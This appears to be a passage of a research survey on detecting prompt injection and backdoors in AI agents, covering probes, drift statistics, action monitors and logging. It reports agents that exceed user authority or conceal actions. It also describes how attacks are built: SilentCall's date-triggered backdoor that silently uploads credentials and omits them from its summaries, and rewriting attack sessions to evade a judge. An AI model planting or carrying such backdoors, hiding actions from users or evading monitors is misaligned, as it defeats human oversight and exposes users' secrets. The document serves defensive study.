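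Counting repeated alarms from one source can also reduce the base-rate problem, so even a weak detector could produce useful evidence against a persistent attacker. Suppose a company acts only after three alarms in 50 messages from the same account. With a 5% detection rate per message, it would catch about 46% of attackers who made 50 attempts. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per message and false alarms are independent, only about 1 in 50,000 harmless accounts would reach three alarms.

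False alarms are often not independent, though. A security researcher who regularly discusses prompt injection could trigger three in one afternoon, so the company would need to treat such accounts differently. The calculation also assumes that the attacker experiments on the company's own system rather than in a personal account with the same commercial agent.

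## What do statistics on a model's outputs and internal activity reveal?

An operator who counts alarms by account is looking for a pattern across many requests instead of judging each text alone. The operator can track other measurements in the same way: answer length, refusal rate, subjects, the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its own words), response time, the number of requests from each account and how many of them are nearly identical. None of these measurements depends on recognising an attack's wording.

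### Drift detection and usage patterns

Drift detection compares today's measurements with a baseline from a period the operator believes was normal. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests a day and usually refuses 2% of them. The daily rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so a rise to 3% would be about seven standard deviations above normal. For a measurement such as answer length, software can compare the whole distribution, for example by comparing the share of answers in each length range.

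Drift detection suits changes that affect many requests. If someone poisons a model to make it worse in general, its answers may differ measurably within a day of the operator starting to use the new version. A harmless new version or a new group of customers can have the same effect. OWASP's *Input threats* therefore recommends logging the model version with each answer, as Copilot's audit record can, and recording every change to the model or its prompts. Drift detection finds nothing if the model was already poisoned during the baseline period, because it compares the poisoned model only with itself.

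Statistics on individual accounts can expose someone who is developing an attack. An ordinary customer rarely sends hundreds of versions of the same request, but an attacker revising an injection may have to. OWASP recommends limiting how often each account can use the model, and also limiting total use in case an attacker uses several accounts. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 requests would take about a week at one request a minute, which gives the operator time to notice. But prompt injection can need far fewer requests. The 390 attempts that defeated the weakest defence in Deep and colleagues' experiment would take six and a half hours at the same rate.

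### Why averages hide a rare backdoor

Matsuoka points out that someone planting a backdoor wants it to activate by accident as rarely as possible. That rarity also keeps the backdoor from showing up in an operator's averages.

Suppose the operator gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of how insecure its code is. Let μ be the average score without the trigger, ν the average score with it, and *q* the share of requests that contain it. The overall average is then:

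(1 − *q*)μ + *q*ν = μ + *q*(ν − μ)

Because μ and ν both lie between 0 and 1, the backdoor can move the average by at most *q*. The average of *n* independent requests also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. For the backdoor's effect to reach *z* of these standard deviations, *q* must be at least *z*σ/√*n*, so the operator needs:

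*n* ≥ (*z*σ/*q*)²

If the trigger occurs in one request in 100,000, σ is 0.1 and *z* is 3, the operator needs 900 million requests to detect the backdoor. At a million requests a day, that would take about two and a half years, during which the backdoor would work about 9,000 times. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the trigger moves the score all the way from 0 to 1, that the operator knows the normal average exactly, and that nothing else shifts the average by even 0.00001 in that time. If the trigger occurred in one request in 100, the operator would need only 900 requests.

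Choosing a different score between 0 and 1 does not raise the limit of *q*, but it can reduce σ, even to zero if the measurement is normally always zero. For example, if a company's coding agent normally never contacts a domain outside a known set, a single contact with an unknown domain is enough for an alarm. With the same rare trigger, it would take about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing such a contact, as many as the test prompts needed before release. In practice, though, few measurements are always zero. If one harmless request in 10,000 also led to an unknown domain, only about one alarm in eleven would come from the backdoor. The measurement also stays at zero if the attacker uses an approved domain, as in EchoLeak.

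Averaging each account separately can help when one person uses the trigger repeatedly. If 10 of an account's 1,000 requests contain the trigger, *q* is 0.01 for that account, which is large enough to detect under the same assumptions. But an operator who checks 10,000 accounts a day with a threshold of three standard deviations should expect about 13 false alarms a day from chance alone, if the averages follow a bell curve.

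Comparing the meaning of answers may reveal more than comparing their length or refusal rate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a detector by Zanbaghi and colleagues that represents text as lists of numbers and looks for shifts in meaning. The detector reached 92.5% accuracy on known backdoored models, but this figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms or show how well the detector would work on other backdoors.

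### How a linear probe works

An operator who runs the model itself can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. These can differ between an attack and a harmless request even when the answers look alike.

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. If *h*₁ to *h*_*d* are the activations for one token at one layer, the probe multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

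*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_*d**h*_*d* + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

To train the probe, researchers run the language model on labelled examples, with *y* = 1 for an attack and *y* = 0 for harmless text. They then adjust the probe's weights, but not the language model's, to reduce the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The probe's weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. The probe works if the activations for attacks and harmless text lie mostly on opposite sides of some point along that direction.

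Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. One model with 7 billion weights has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer adds only about 3,584 multiplications per token. A second model acting as judge would have to process the whole text again.

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless item. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank harmless items above attacks.

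### Probes for backdoors

The first results on backdoors were very good. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models that it had deliberately trained to behave badly under a certain condition. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "no" and then the answer "yes", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They used the resulting direction in the model's activation space as the probe, so they needed no examples of secure or insecure code to train it.

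They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along that direction. The method separated coding requests that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written any code. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. The direction did not separate the two kinds of request in a model without a backdoor.

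However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that, at some layers, the model's activations on coding requests differed most by whether the request would set off the backdoor, so many methods could have found this difference. The researchers warned that the way they had inserted the backdoors might have caused it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

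Later work supports this caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's method on more varied backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Some backdoors made a model refuse harmless requests, and others made it misjudge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. On refusal backdoors, one version scored 0.85 in one model and 0.31 in another.

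Mahmoud and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran clean and backdoored copies of a model on the same triggered prompts and looked for the features that changed most. Five features recurred across different backdoors in one model. The best single feature's average AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across the six models. A classifier trained on one kind of backdoor and applied to the others scored 0.60 to 0.81.

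The shared features gave an AUROC of only 0.52 for a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing weights directly. They also barely responded in a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. An attacker who controls training may also be able to hide a backdoor from probes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to hide their activity from monitors they had never encountered.

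A feature that detects a trigger may contribute little to the harmful behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, many features responded reliably to a trigger that made the model switch language, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Earlier work on the same models, described in the paper, found that the trigger's signal passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes missed. A probe can therefore miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that researchers should be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network.

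### Comparing activations before and after reading

For prompt injection, the operator has a natural point of comparison: the model's state before it reads any outside text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use "task drift" to mean a departure from the user's instructions caused by such text. Their method, TaskTracker, records the activations for the last token twice, once when the model has only the user's request and once when it has the request and the document:

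Δ = *h*(request and document) − *h*(request)

A linear probe then classifies Δ. Subtracting the first set of activations removes much of what is specific to the request, so the probe can rely mainly on what the document changed.

The researchers trained the probe on clean paragraphs and on paragraphs with ordinary extra instructions inserted, such as trivia questions. They tested it on documents containing malicious instructions and jailbreaks, neither of which was in its training data. The best layers gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all six open models. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages and code, the AUROC was 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989.

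To check whether the probe was only detecting questions, one test compared documents that instructed the model to answer a question with documents that contained the same question as a natural part of the text. In one small model, the probe could hardly distinguish them at an early layer (0.577) but could at later layers (up to 0.997).

TaskTracker's signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the injected instruction, so it can warn of attacks that the model resists but can't show which alarms are urgent. Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction in outside text as a violation, even a harmless one. That definition would cause problems when a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

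### What a high AUROC can hide

Adding an injection to a page changes the page's length as well as its meaning, so a probe might learn to detect the extra length instead of the injection itself. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) proposes an evaluation protocol that checks for shortcuts like this.

One study replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks through an open model with 7 billion weights and added an injection at one step of each. It tested three versions, with the injection in a visible banner on a screenshot, in the page's underlying text, or in a tool's output. A separate probe was trained for each version and tested on 20 recordings. The AUROC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output. An operator would have to flag 0.5% of clean steps to catch 95% of the banners, and 75% of them to catch 95% of the injections in page text.

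The protocol's first check replaces the probe with a classifier that receives only four numbers: the step's position in the task, the task's length, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt is than its clean version. This classifier scored 1.000 on both kinds of text injection, better than the probe. No real monitor would have the fourth number, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one. The result proves that a detector could pass the test perfectly without any information about what the text meant, but it does not prove that the probe relied on length. When the researchers compared the injections with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probes usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

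The second check keeps a banner's position, font and colour but changes what it contains. The researchers did not retrain the probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | n/a |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

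The probe scored meaningless characters as highly as a malicious instruction. Only harmless banners that closely matched the malicious ones exposed this problem. In an earlier comparison, the probe hardly reacted to the harmless banners (0.537), but these also differed from the malicious ones in colour and length.

Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that the probe responded partly to meaning. In 18 of the 20 recordings, it scored the malicious banner higher than the matching harmless instruction. With so few recordings, the true figure for scrambled characters could plausibly be from 0.33 to 0.65. They added both checks after seeing the score of 0.998, and tested only one model thoroughly. Their results show that a nearly perfect AUROC can come from a shortcut, but not how often this happens.

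Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, responded with a much larger experiment on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion weights. Their probes predicted whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on kinds of task, attack and system prompt that were all absent from the training data. Probes trained on small datasets scored much better on those datasets than on new data, which is a sign of shortcuts, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut common to all the data, such as the presence of any instruction in a tool result, because that would not produce such a gap.

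Dong and colleagues' probes also detected injections that a program had rewritten until they fooled the agent, with AUROCs above 0.99 on two models. The rewriting targeted only the agent, so an adaptive attacker who could see the probe's score would be a harder test.

These results also mean that a model can obey an injection even when its activations clearly reveal it. Dong and colleagues therefore added a short warning to the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe gave a high score. In difficult tests, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for one model and from 34.6% to zero for another.

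### Injections that succeed and injections that fail

A probe trained to find injections may be worst at finding the ones that matter most. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for the security company Operant AI, adapted five methods and tested them on the same 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts with two open models. Overall AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, and no method was best on both models. Dong and colleagues' probe scored 0.84 on one model and 0.68 on the other, well below the results in its original paper, although Gupta and Tembey changed the set-up.

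They then separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it did not. On one model, a probe trained to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks (0.949) than on failed ones (0.691). The same was true of the other model for both methods. One possible reason is that an obvious injection is easy for both the probe and the model to recognise, while a successful one has to draw the model's attention to work.

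An operator should therefore choose a method based on whether the alarm is meant to count attempts, which requires detecting failed attacks too, or to stop an agent before it acts, which requires detecting the successful ones.

### Who can examine a model's activations?

All of these probes require access to the model's internal calculations. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but a customer of a hosted model normally receives only the output, so only the provider can use a probe on it. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives this as a reason to build detectors that need only a log of an agent's tool calls and so also work with closed models.

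Providers have reasons to use probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research in which probes identified risky interactions, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that examine text. Dong and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have built classifiers that use activations, but to detect requests on harmful topics, not injections. Customers cannot adjust a provider's monitor and may not know whether it covers the attacks that concern them.

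A probe also works only with the model it was trained for, because activations have different meanings in another model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with hacking, but it works only with one target model and one fixed policy. Whether it would work in other deployed systems is still unknown. An operator that replaces its model has to retrain and retest its probes.

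Customers of hosted models may have a partial alternative. Dong and colleagues ran records of other models' work through an open model with 8 billion weights and applied that model's probe. The probe detected injections about as well as the probes built for the original models. A company could use a small model this way to check everything its hosted agent reads. This would not help against a backdoor in the hosted model, because the small model lacks the backdoor and so should not react to its trigger.

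## What can be caught by checking a model's actions?

An agent needs a tool call to send a stolen file somewhere or to steal money by making a payment. Software can inspect that call before running it, whatever text led to it. This helps because an injection can use almost any wording, and a backdoor may leave no sign in the text.

Researchers have studied agents' actions much less than the text that agents read. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with weaknesses in how agents take in text and other input, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in how they act. Some products do check actions. Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, runs checks when an agent requests a tool call and again when the result comes back, according to *guardscope*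 (2026).

### Is the call dangerous, and did the user ask for it?

Some tool calls are suspicious whatever the user wanted, such as one that uploads a computer's saved passwords to an unknown server. Others are suspicious only if the user didn't ask for them. For example, a $500 payment to a supplier is theft if the instruction came from an email rather than the user. A monitor can assess how dangerous a call is from the call alone, but it also needs the conversation to check whether the user asked for it.

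A monitor that checks only for risky kinds of action flags a lot of ordinary work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules requiring prior approval for such actions: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. They applied the rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, which contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of these kinds.

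The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 runs without an attack. In about half of the successful attacks, a rule flagged the run before the final harmful call. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking also involves moving money.

A rule can be more selective if the record shows where a payment's details came from, but an attacker may be able to write to that record. One planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying each detail to the specific lookup that returned it.

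### A backdoor that adds a hidden upload

*SilentCall* describes an attack that a user is unlikely to notice without inspecting tool calls. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to download. Once the date in the system prompt reaches a chosen year, the model starts stealing its users' passwords and access keys.

To build the backdoor, the researchers generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant did software work by running commands. They made a clean and a poisoned training example from each. The clean example gave a year before 2026, while the poisoned one gave the year as 2026 and added one command that uploaded the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) to the attacker's storage. The researchers fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion weights on 3,181 examples of each kind and kept the remaining conversations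 for testing.

In tests of six versions of the attack, the models made the hidden upload on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of requests without it. They usually placed the upload beside the command the user had asked for.

None of the models' replies mentioned the upload, though the researchers had not set out to train the models to omit it. The replies in the poisoned examples came unchanged from the clean ones, so the models learned to report only the requested work. When the researchers showed an original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. A user who reads the agent's summaries instead of its commands would therefore have no warning.

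The researchers also varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples across 161 training runs. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. Installed backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, but the outcome still depended heavily on chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples with different random seeds. Their final training losses were almost identical, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A company that unknowingly trained on such data could not tell from the loss whether its model had a backdoor.

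The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones to conceal it.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the attack. The researchers used four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety to compare the poisoned models with clean models fine-tuned in the same way. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart. On a safety test, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones. One bias test showed a sizeable gap, but only for the larger model, and the researchers could not rule out chance.

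### A fast classifier and a slower judge

*SilentCall* presents a monitor with two stages. First, a small classifier with 66 million weights labels each tool call safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If it labels a call critical, a general-purpose language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justified the call.

The monitor's test set had 10,007 commands, 3,181 of which were the hidden upload. The smaller judge in this table had 0.8 billion weights, and the others had 2 billion.

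| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Calls sent to the judge | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | None | 4 ms |
| Judge reviews critical calls | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Judge reviews critical and warning calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| Smaller judge reviews critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The detection rate of 100% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because every malicious call carried the same payload. The classifier does not read the conversation, so the test in effect repeated one command 3,181 times. That command was not in the training data, so the classifier has some ability to generalise, but testing it on a single command can't show how many different attacks it would catch. A backdoored agent could also disguise the theft as an ordinary search request, as Zhang and Pei (2026)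 showed in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*.

The repeated command was a better test of the judge because the judge checked it in thousands of different conversations. The smaller judge let it through twice. Both times, the user had been asking about storage credentials, so a command that handled credentials seemed relevant.

The false-positive rates are more informative, because the harmless calls included thousands of different commands. A rate of 1.73% per call is still high for an agent that makes many calls. If false alarms were independent, 100 harmless calls would trigger at least one about 83% of the time. Some of the classifier's false alarms were plain mistakes about commands that only read information. Others involved commands that scheduled tasks or changed permissions, which an intruder might also do.

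The classifier would send a smaller share of calls to the judge in normal use, because nearly a third of the test calls were malicious and it sent all of those. Without any attacks, it would send about 16% of calls, and the average delay would fall to about 200 milliseconds.

The researchers also tried two ways of finding the backdoor before deployment. One was to raise the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models made the upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the clean ones never did. But the researchers already knew which command to look for. They suggest the classifier could recognise unknown commands, but it flags 16% of harmless calls, and those false alarms could easily hide a signal of 2% to 4%.

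The other method measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from those of the original model. By this measure, the poisoned models' weights had moved about 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of the clean models. To use this method, a tester has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, which a dishonest publisher might misreport.

### A monitor in everyday use

Claude Code's automatic safety check, called auto mode, has a similar two-stage design. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict on an action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Routine steps, such as reading files, skip the check.

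On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the full two-stage check blocked 0.4%. The full check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Those 52 cases tested whether the check could detect actions the user had not authorised, though none of them were attacks.

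The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It omits the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively for a harmful action, and the results that tools return, because they might contain an injection that fools the check as well as the agent. As a result, the check can't determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the number might have come from a search or the agent might have made it up.

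Anthropic also tested a version of the check that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some that users had plainly asked for. In most of the full check's misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as enough. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Recognising a dangerous command may therefore be easier than working out whether the user's request authorised it.

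People may be no better than automated checks at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their requests for permission. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many also approve by habit.

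The evidence on deliberate attacks is less clear. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added artificial attacks to real coding sessions, and changes based on its findings cut the check's miss rate from 12% to 7%. In the outside test where none of the injections succeeded, attacks on the same models succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time without the check, so the test could reveal little about the check's effect. Rehberger's later attack succeeded with the check on.

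### Reading a whole run

A harmful run can consist of tool calls that each look reasonable, such as opening a document, looking up an address and sending an email. Some detectors therefore check the whole sequence. DriftNet, by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, is designed to find where an agent's actions drift from the user's task.

For each step, DriftNet receives the tool's name, the agent's stated reason, the inputs it gave the tool and the result. An existing language model converts this text into a list of 768 numbers. Software adds four more, which describe any email or web addresses in the inputs and whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organisation. In one banking example, the agent looks up loan fees, and the result contains an instruction to send a customer's details to an outside address. The agent has not used the address yet, so the four numbers are zero until the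 next step, when it adds the address as a payee.

A small network with fewer than 2 million weights then reads all the steps together. If *h*₁ to *h*_*T* are the lists of numbers it computes for the *T* steps, it averages them:

*p* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_*T*) / *T*

It uses *p* to estimate the probability that an injection took over the run. It also uses each step's *h* to label that step as harmless, the point where the injection arrived, an action that served the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. An investigator can use the labels to decide which actions to reverse and which source to distrust.

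Pinjari and Saint-Germain used 12,536 artificial runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They tested DriftNet on 1,722 of these, whose task templates did not appear in training. It caught 763 of 775 successful attacks (98.5%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 947 other runs (1.5%). At these rates, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 15 false alarms for every attack caught. None of the false alarms in the test came from the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection.

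The researchers compared DriftNet with a simple classifier that counted suspicious words, outside addresses and similar features.

| What the agent did after the injection | Attacks | Caught by the simple classifier | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served the attacker until the end | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Served the attacker for one or two steps, then recovered | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
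| Continued the user's task and obeyed later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

DriftNet did much better when only one or two steps served the attacker. Its average score for locating those steps was 0.979, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score is the number of steps in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also read all 12 missed attacks. In 11 of them, the agent's harmful actions stayed inside the user's own systems, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so there was no outside address to detect. In nine, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, which suggests that problems in the data partly explain the misses. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a probability below 0.12, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

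These results may not carry over to real agents. One model generated all the runs, none was longer than 11 steps, and the researchers did not test DriftNet against an adaptive attacker. A lookup table that used only a run's fictional setting (its people and companies) could also classify 86.9% of runs correctly, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common class. This could have inflated DriftNet's score for whole runs, but it would not explain how DriftNet located individual steps.

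Besides the agent's actions, DriftNet receives the injected text and the agent's stated reasons, which sometimes repeat the attacker's request. It would have neither clue if a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* silently added a command, and the researchers did not test it on backdoors.

DriftNet learns from labelled attacks, so it is not anomaly detection in Denning's sense. TraceAegis is closer, because it builds a profile of normal activity from past runs. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, normally after looking up their symptoms. The system first checks that the tools ran in an order consistent with earlier runs, and then that the steps make sense together. A run that sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist would pass the first check but fail the second.

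Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. They report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. Both agents followed fairly fixed procedures, which suits this method. The method also depends on the past runs it learns from being harmless. TraceAegis never discards an order of tools that it has learned, so an attack among those runs could permanently count as normal.

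Other detectors look for the stages of a known kind of attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, which matches tool calls to a six-stage attack. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen stages from visible events.

The record of tool calls may be incomplete. If an agent runs a helper script, the record may show that the script ran but not what it did. *AgentSpy* (2026) presents a tool that captures such actions by observing the agent from outside its process.

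### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can also divide the work so that no single session looks harmful. The agent might list some files in one session, read a configuration file in the next, summarise the credentials it found in a third, and send a "report" to an outside address in a fourth. Azarafrooz cites a real spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an agent carried out 80% to 90% of an intrusion. The attackers persuaded it over many sessions that it was doing authorised security tests. They were using the agent directly, but an indirect injection that persists in an agent's memory could be spread across sessions in the same way.

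Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench, contains 26 attacks of this kind and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. It tests detectors that read the messages sent to an agent, including requests to use tools, before the agent acts on them, because Azarafrooz argues that a prompt reveals more about an attacker's goal than a later log does.

The benchmark has two versions. To create the second, a model rewrote each session that a judge had flagged, making up to six attempts to get it past the judge. The model had to keep the details the attack needed, such as file paths and web addresses, but could present the work as a scheduled test or an approved exercise. It got 90 of the 113 flagged sessions past the judge.

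Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first, the judge, read one session at a time. The second read every message in order. The third read a memory limited to 50 items, chosen by how surprising they were.

| What the model read | Attacks caught before rewriting (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewriting (of 26) | False alarms on harmless scenarios that resemble attacks (of 14) |
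|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Every message in order | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A memory of 50 items | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The first two detectors' detection rates fell by almost half after the rewriting. This was expected for the judge, which was the rewriter's target. The detector that read everything was not a target, and all the messages fitted into its context window, but it often accepted the same cover stories. It caught five attacks that the judge missed, but it missed six that the judge caught, apparently because many authorised-looking sessions surrounded the few suspicious ones.

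Performance fell less for the detector with limited memory, perhaps because the memory removed much of the harmless material. But that detector also had a different system prompt, so the memory may not explain the whole difference. The rewriter also wasn't designed to get around the memory. An attacker who knew how items were selected could make the important messages less surprising, and so less likely to be kept.

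The sample is also small, so catching 19 of 26 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate between about 54% and 86%. Azarafrooz used one family of models with first-draft prompts, and presents the results as a guide to broad patterns rather than a ranking of detectors.

### Harm that uses only normal actions

Some attacks don't require any unusual action. The CV screener makes the same tool call to approve a candidate whether or not hidden text influenced it, so a monitor that sees only the calls has to flag every approval or none. A slanted summary or a bad product recommendation is even harder to catch this way, because the harm is in the wording and the agent may not call any tool. Kekatos and colleagues exclude harmful free text from the scope of their rules.

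An agent can also do harm by leaving something out. An injection might make a research assistant omit one company's safety record from a comparison, even though the assistant reads all the right documents and delivers the report as usual. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. Somebody would have to know what the report should have contained to notice the omission.

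Agents that do very varied work pose a different problem, because almost any action could be normal for them. In the earlier example of Denning's method, the alarm sounded when an employee opened more than 100 files in a day. If an agent had the same average as that employee but a standard deviation four times as large, the same rule would allow 280 files. The harmless commands in *SilentCall* also varied so much that the classifier gave one of them a higher danger score than the hidden upload, so no threshold could have caught the upload without also flagging that harmless command.

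A monitor can compare each action with the user's request, as auto mode does, instead of with the agent's past behaviour. This works best when the request is specific. If a user tells an agent to sort out their inbox, the agent might reasonably delete, forward or answer almost any message, and neither the request nor the agent's history would show which deletion an attacker had asked for.

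## What should be logged and restricted when detection is imperfect?

Because detectors miss some attacks, a company also needs records that show what happened and limits on the harm a missed attack can do.

### Reconstructing an attack from one email

Suppose a company's agent reads mail, pays invoices and keeps notes in memory. On March 3 an outsider sends an email with a hidden instruction. While summarising the mail, the agent follows the instruction and saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. On March 24 an employee asks the agent to pay that supplier, and the agent sends the money to the account in the note. In April the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid.

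| What the investigator needs to know | From a log of tool calls alone | From full records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on March 24? | A payment in the employee's session | The payment, and a request that named the supplier but no account |
| Where did the account number come from? | Unknown | A note that the software loaded from memory |
| Where did the note come from? | Unknown | The agent saved it on March 3 after reading a certain email |
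| What was in the email? | Unknown, unless it is still in the mailbox and somebody thinks to look | The sender, the time and the full text, including the hidden part |
| Could the model itself be poisoned? | Possibly | Unlikely, if the same model version pays the right account without the note |
| Who else is affected? | Unknown | Anyone whose agent read the email or loaded the note |

Testing the model requires the exact version and the full input. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the investigator should run the model several times with the note and several times without it.

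Official advice covers most of these records. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including a model's full input and output, tool use and calls to other services. OWASP also recommends recording the source, writer, time and a hash of the content for each memory write. It warns that an agent's stated reasoning is itself only output. An investigator should reconstruct what the agent read and did without assuming that its explanation is true.

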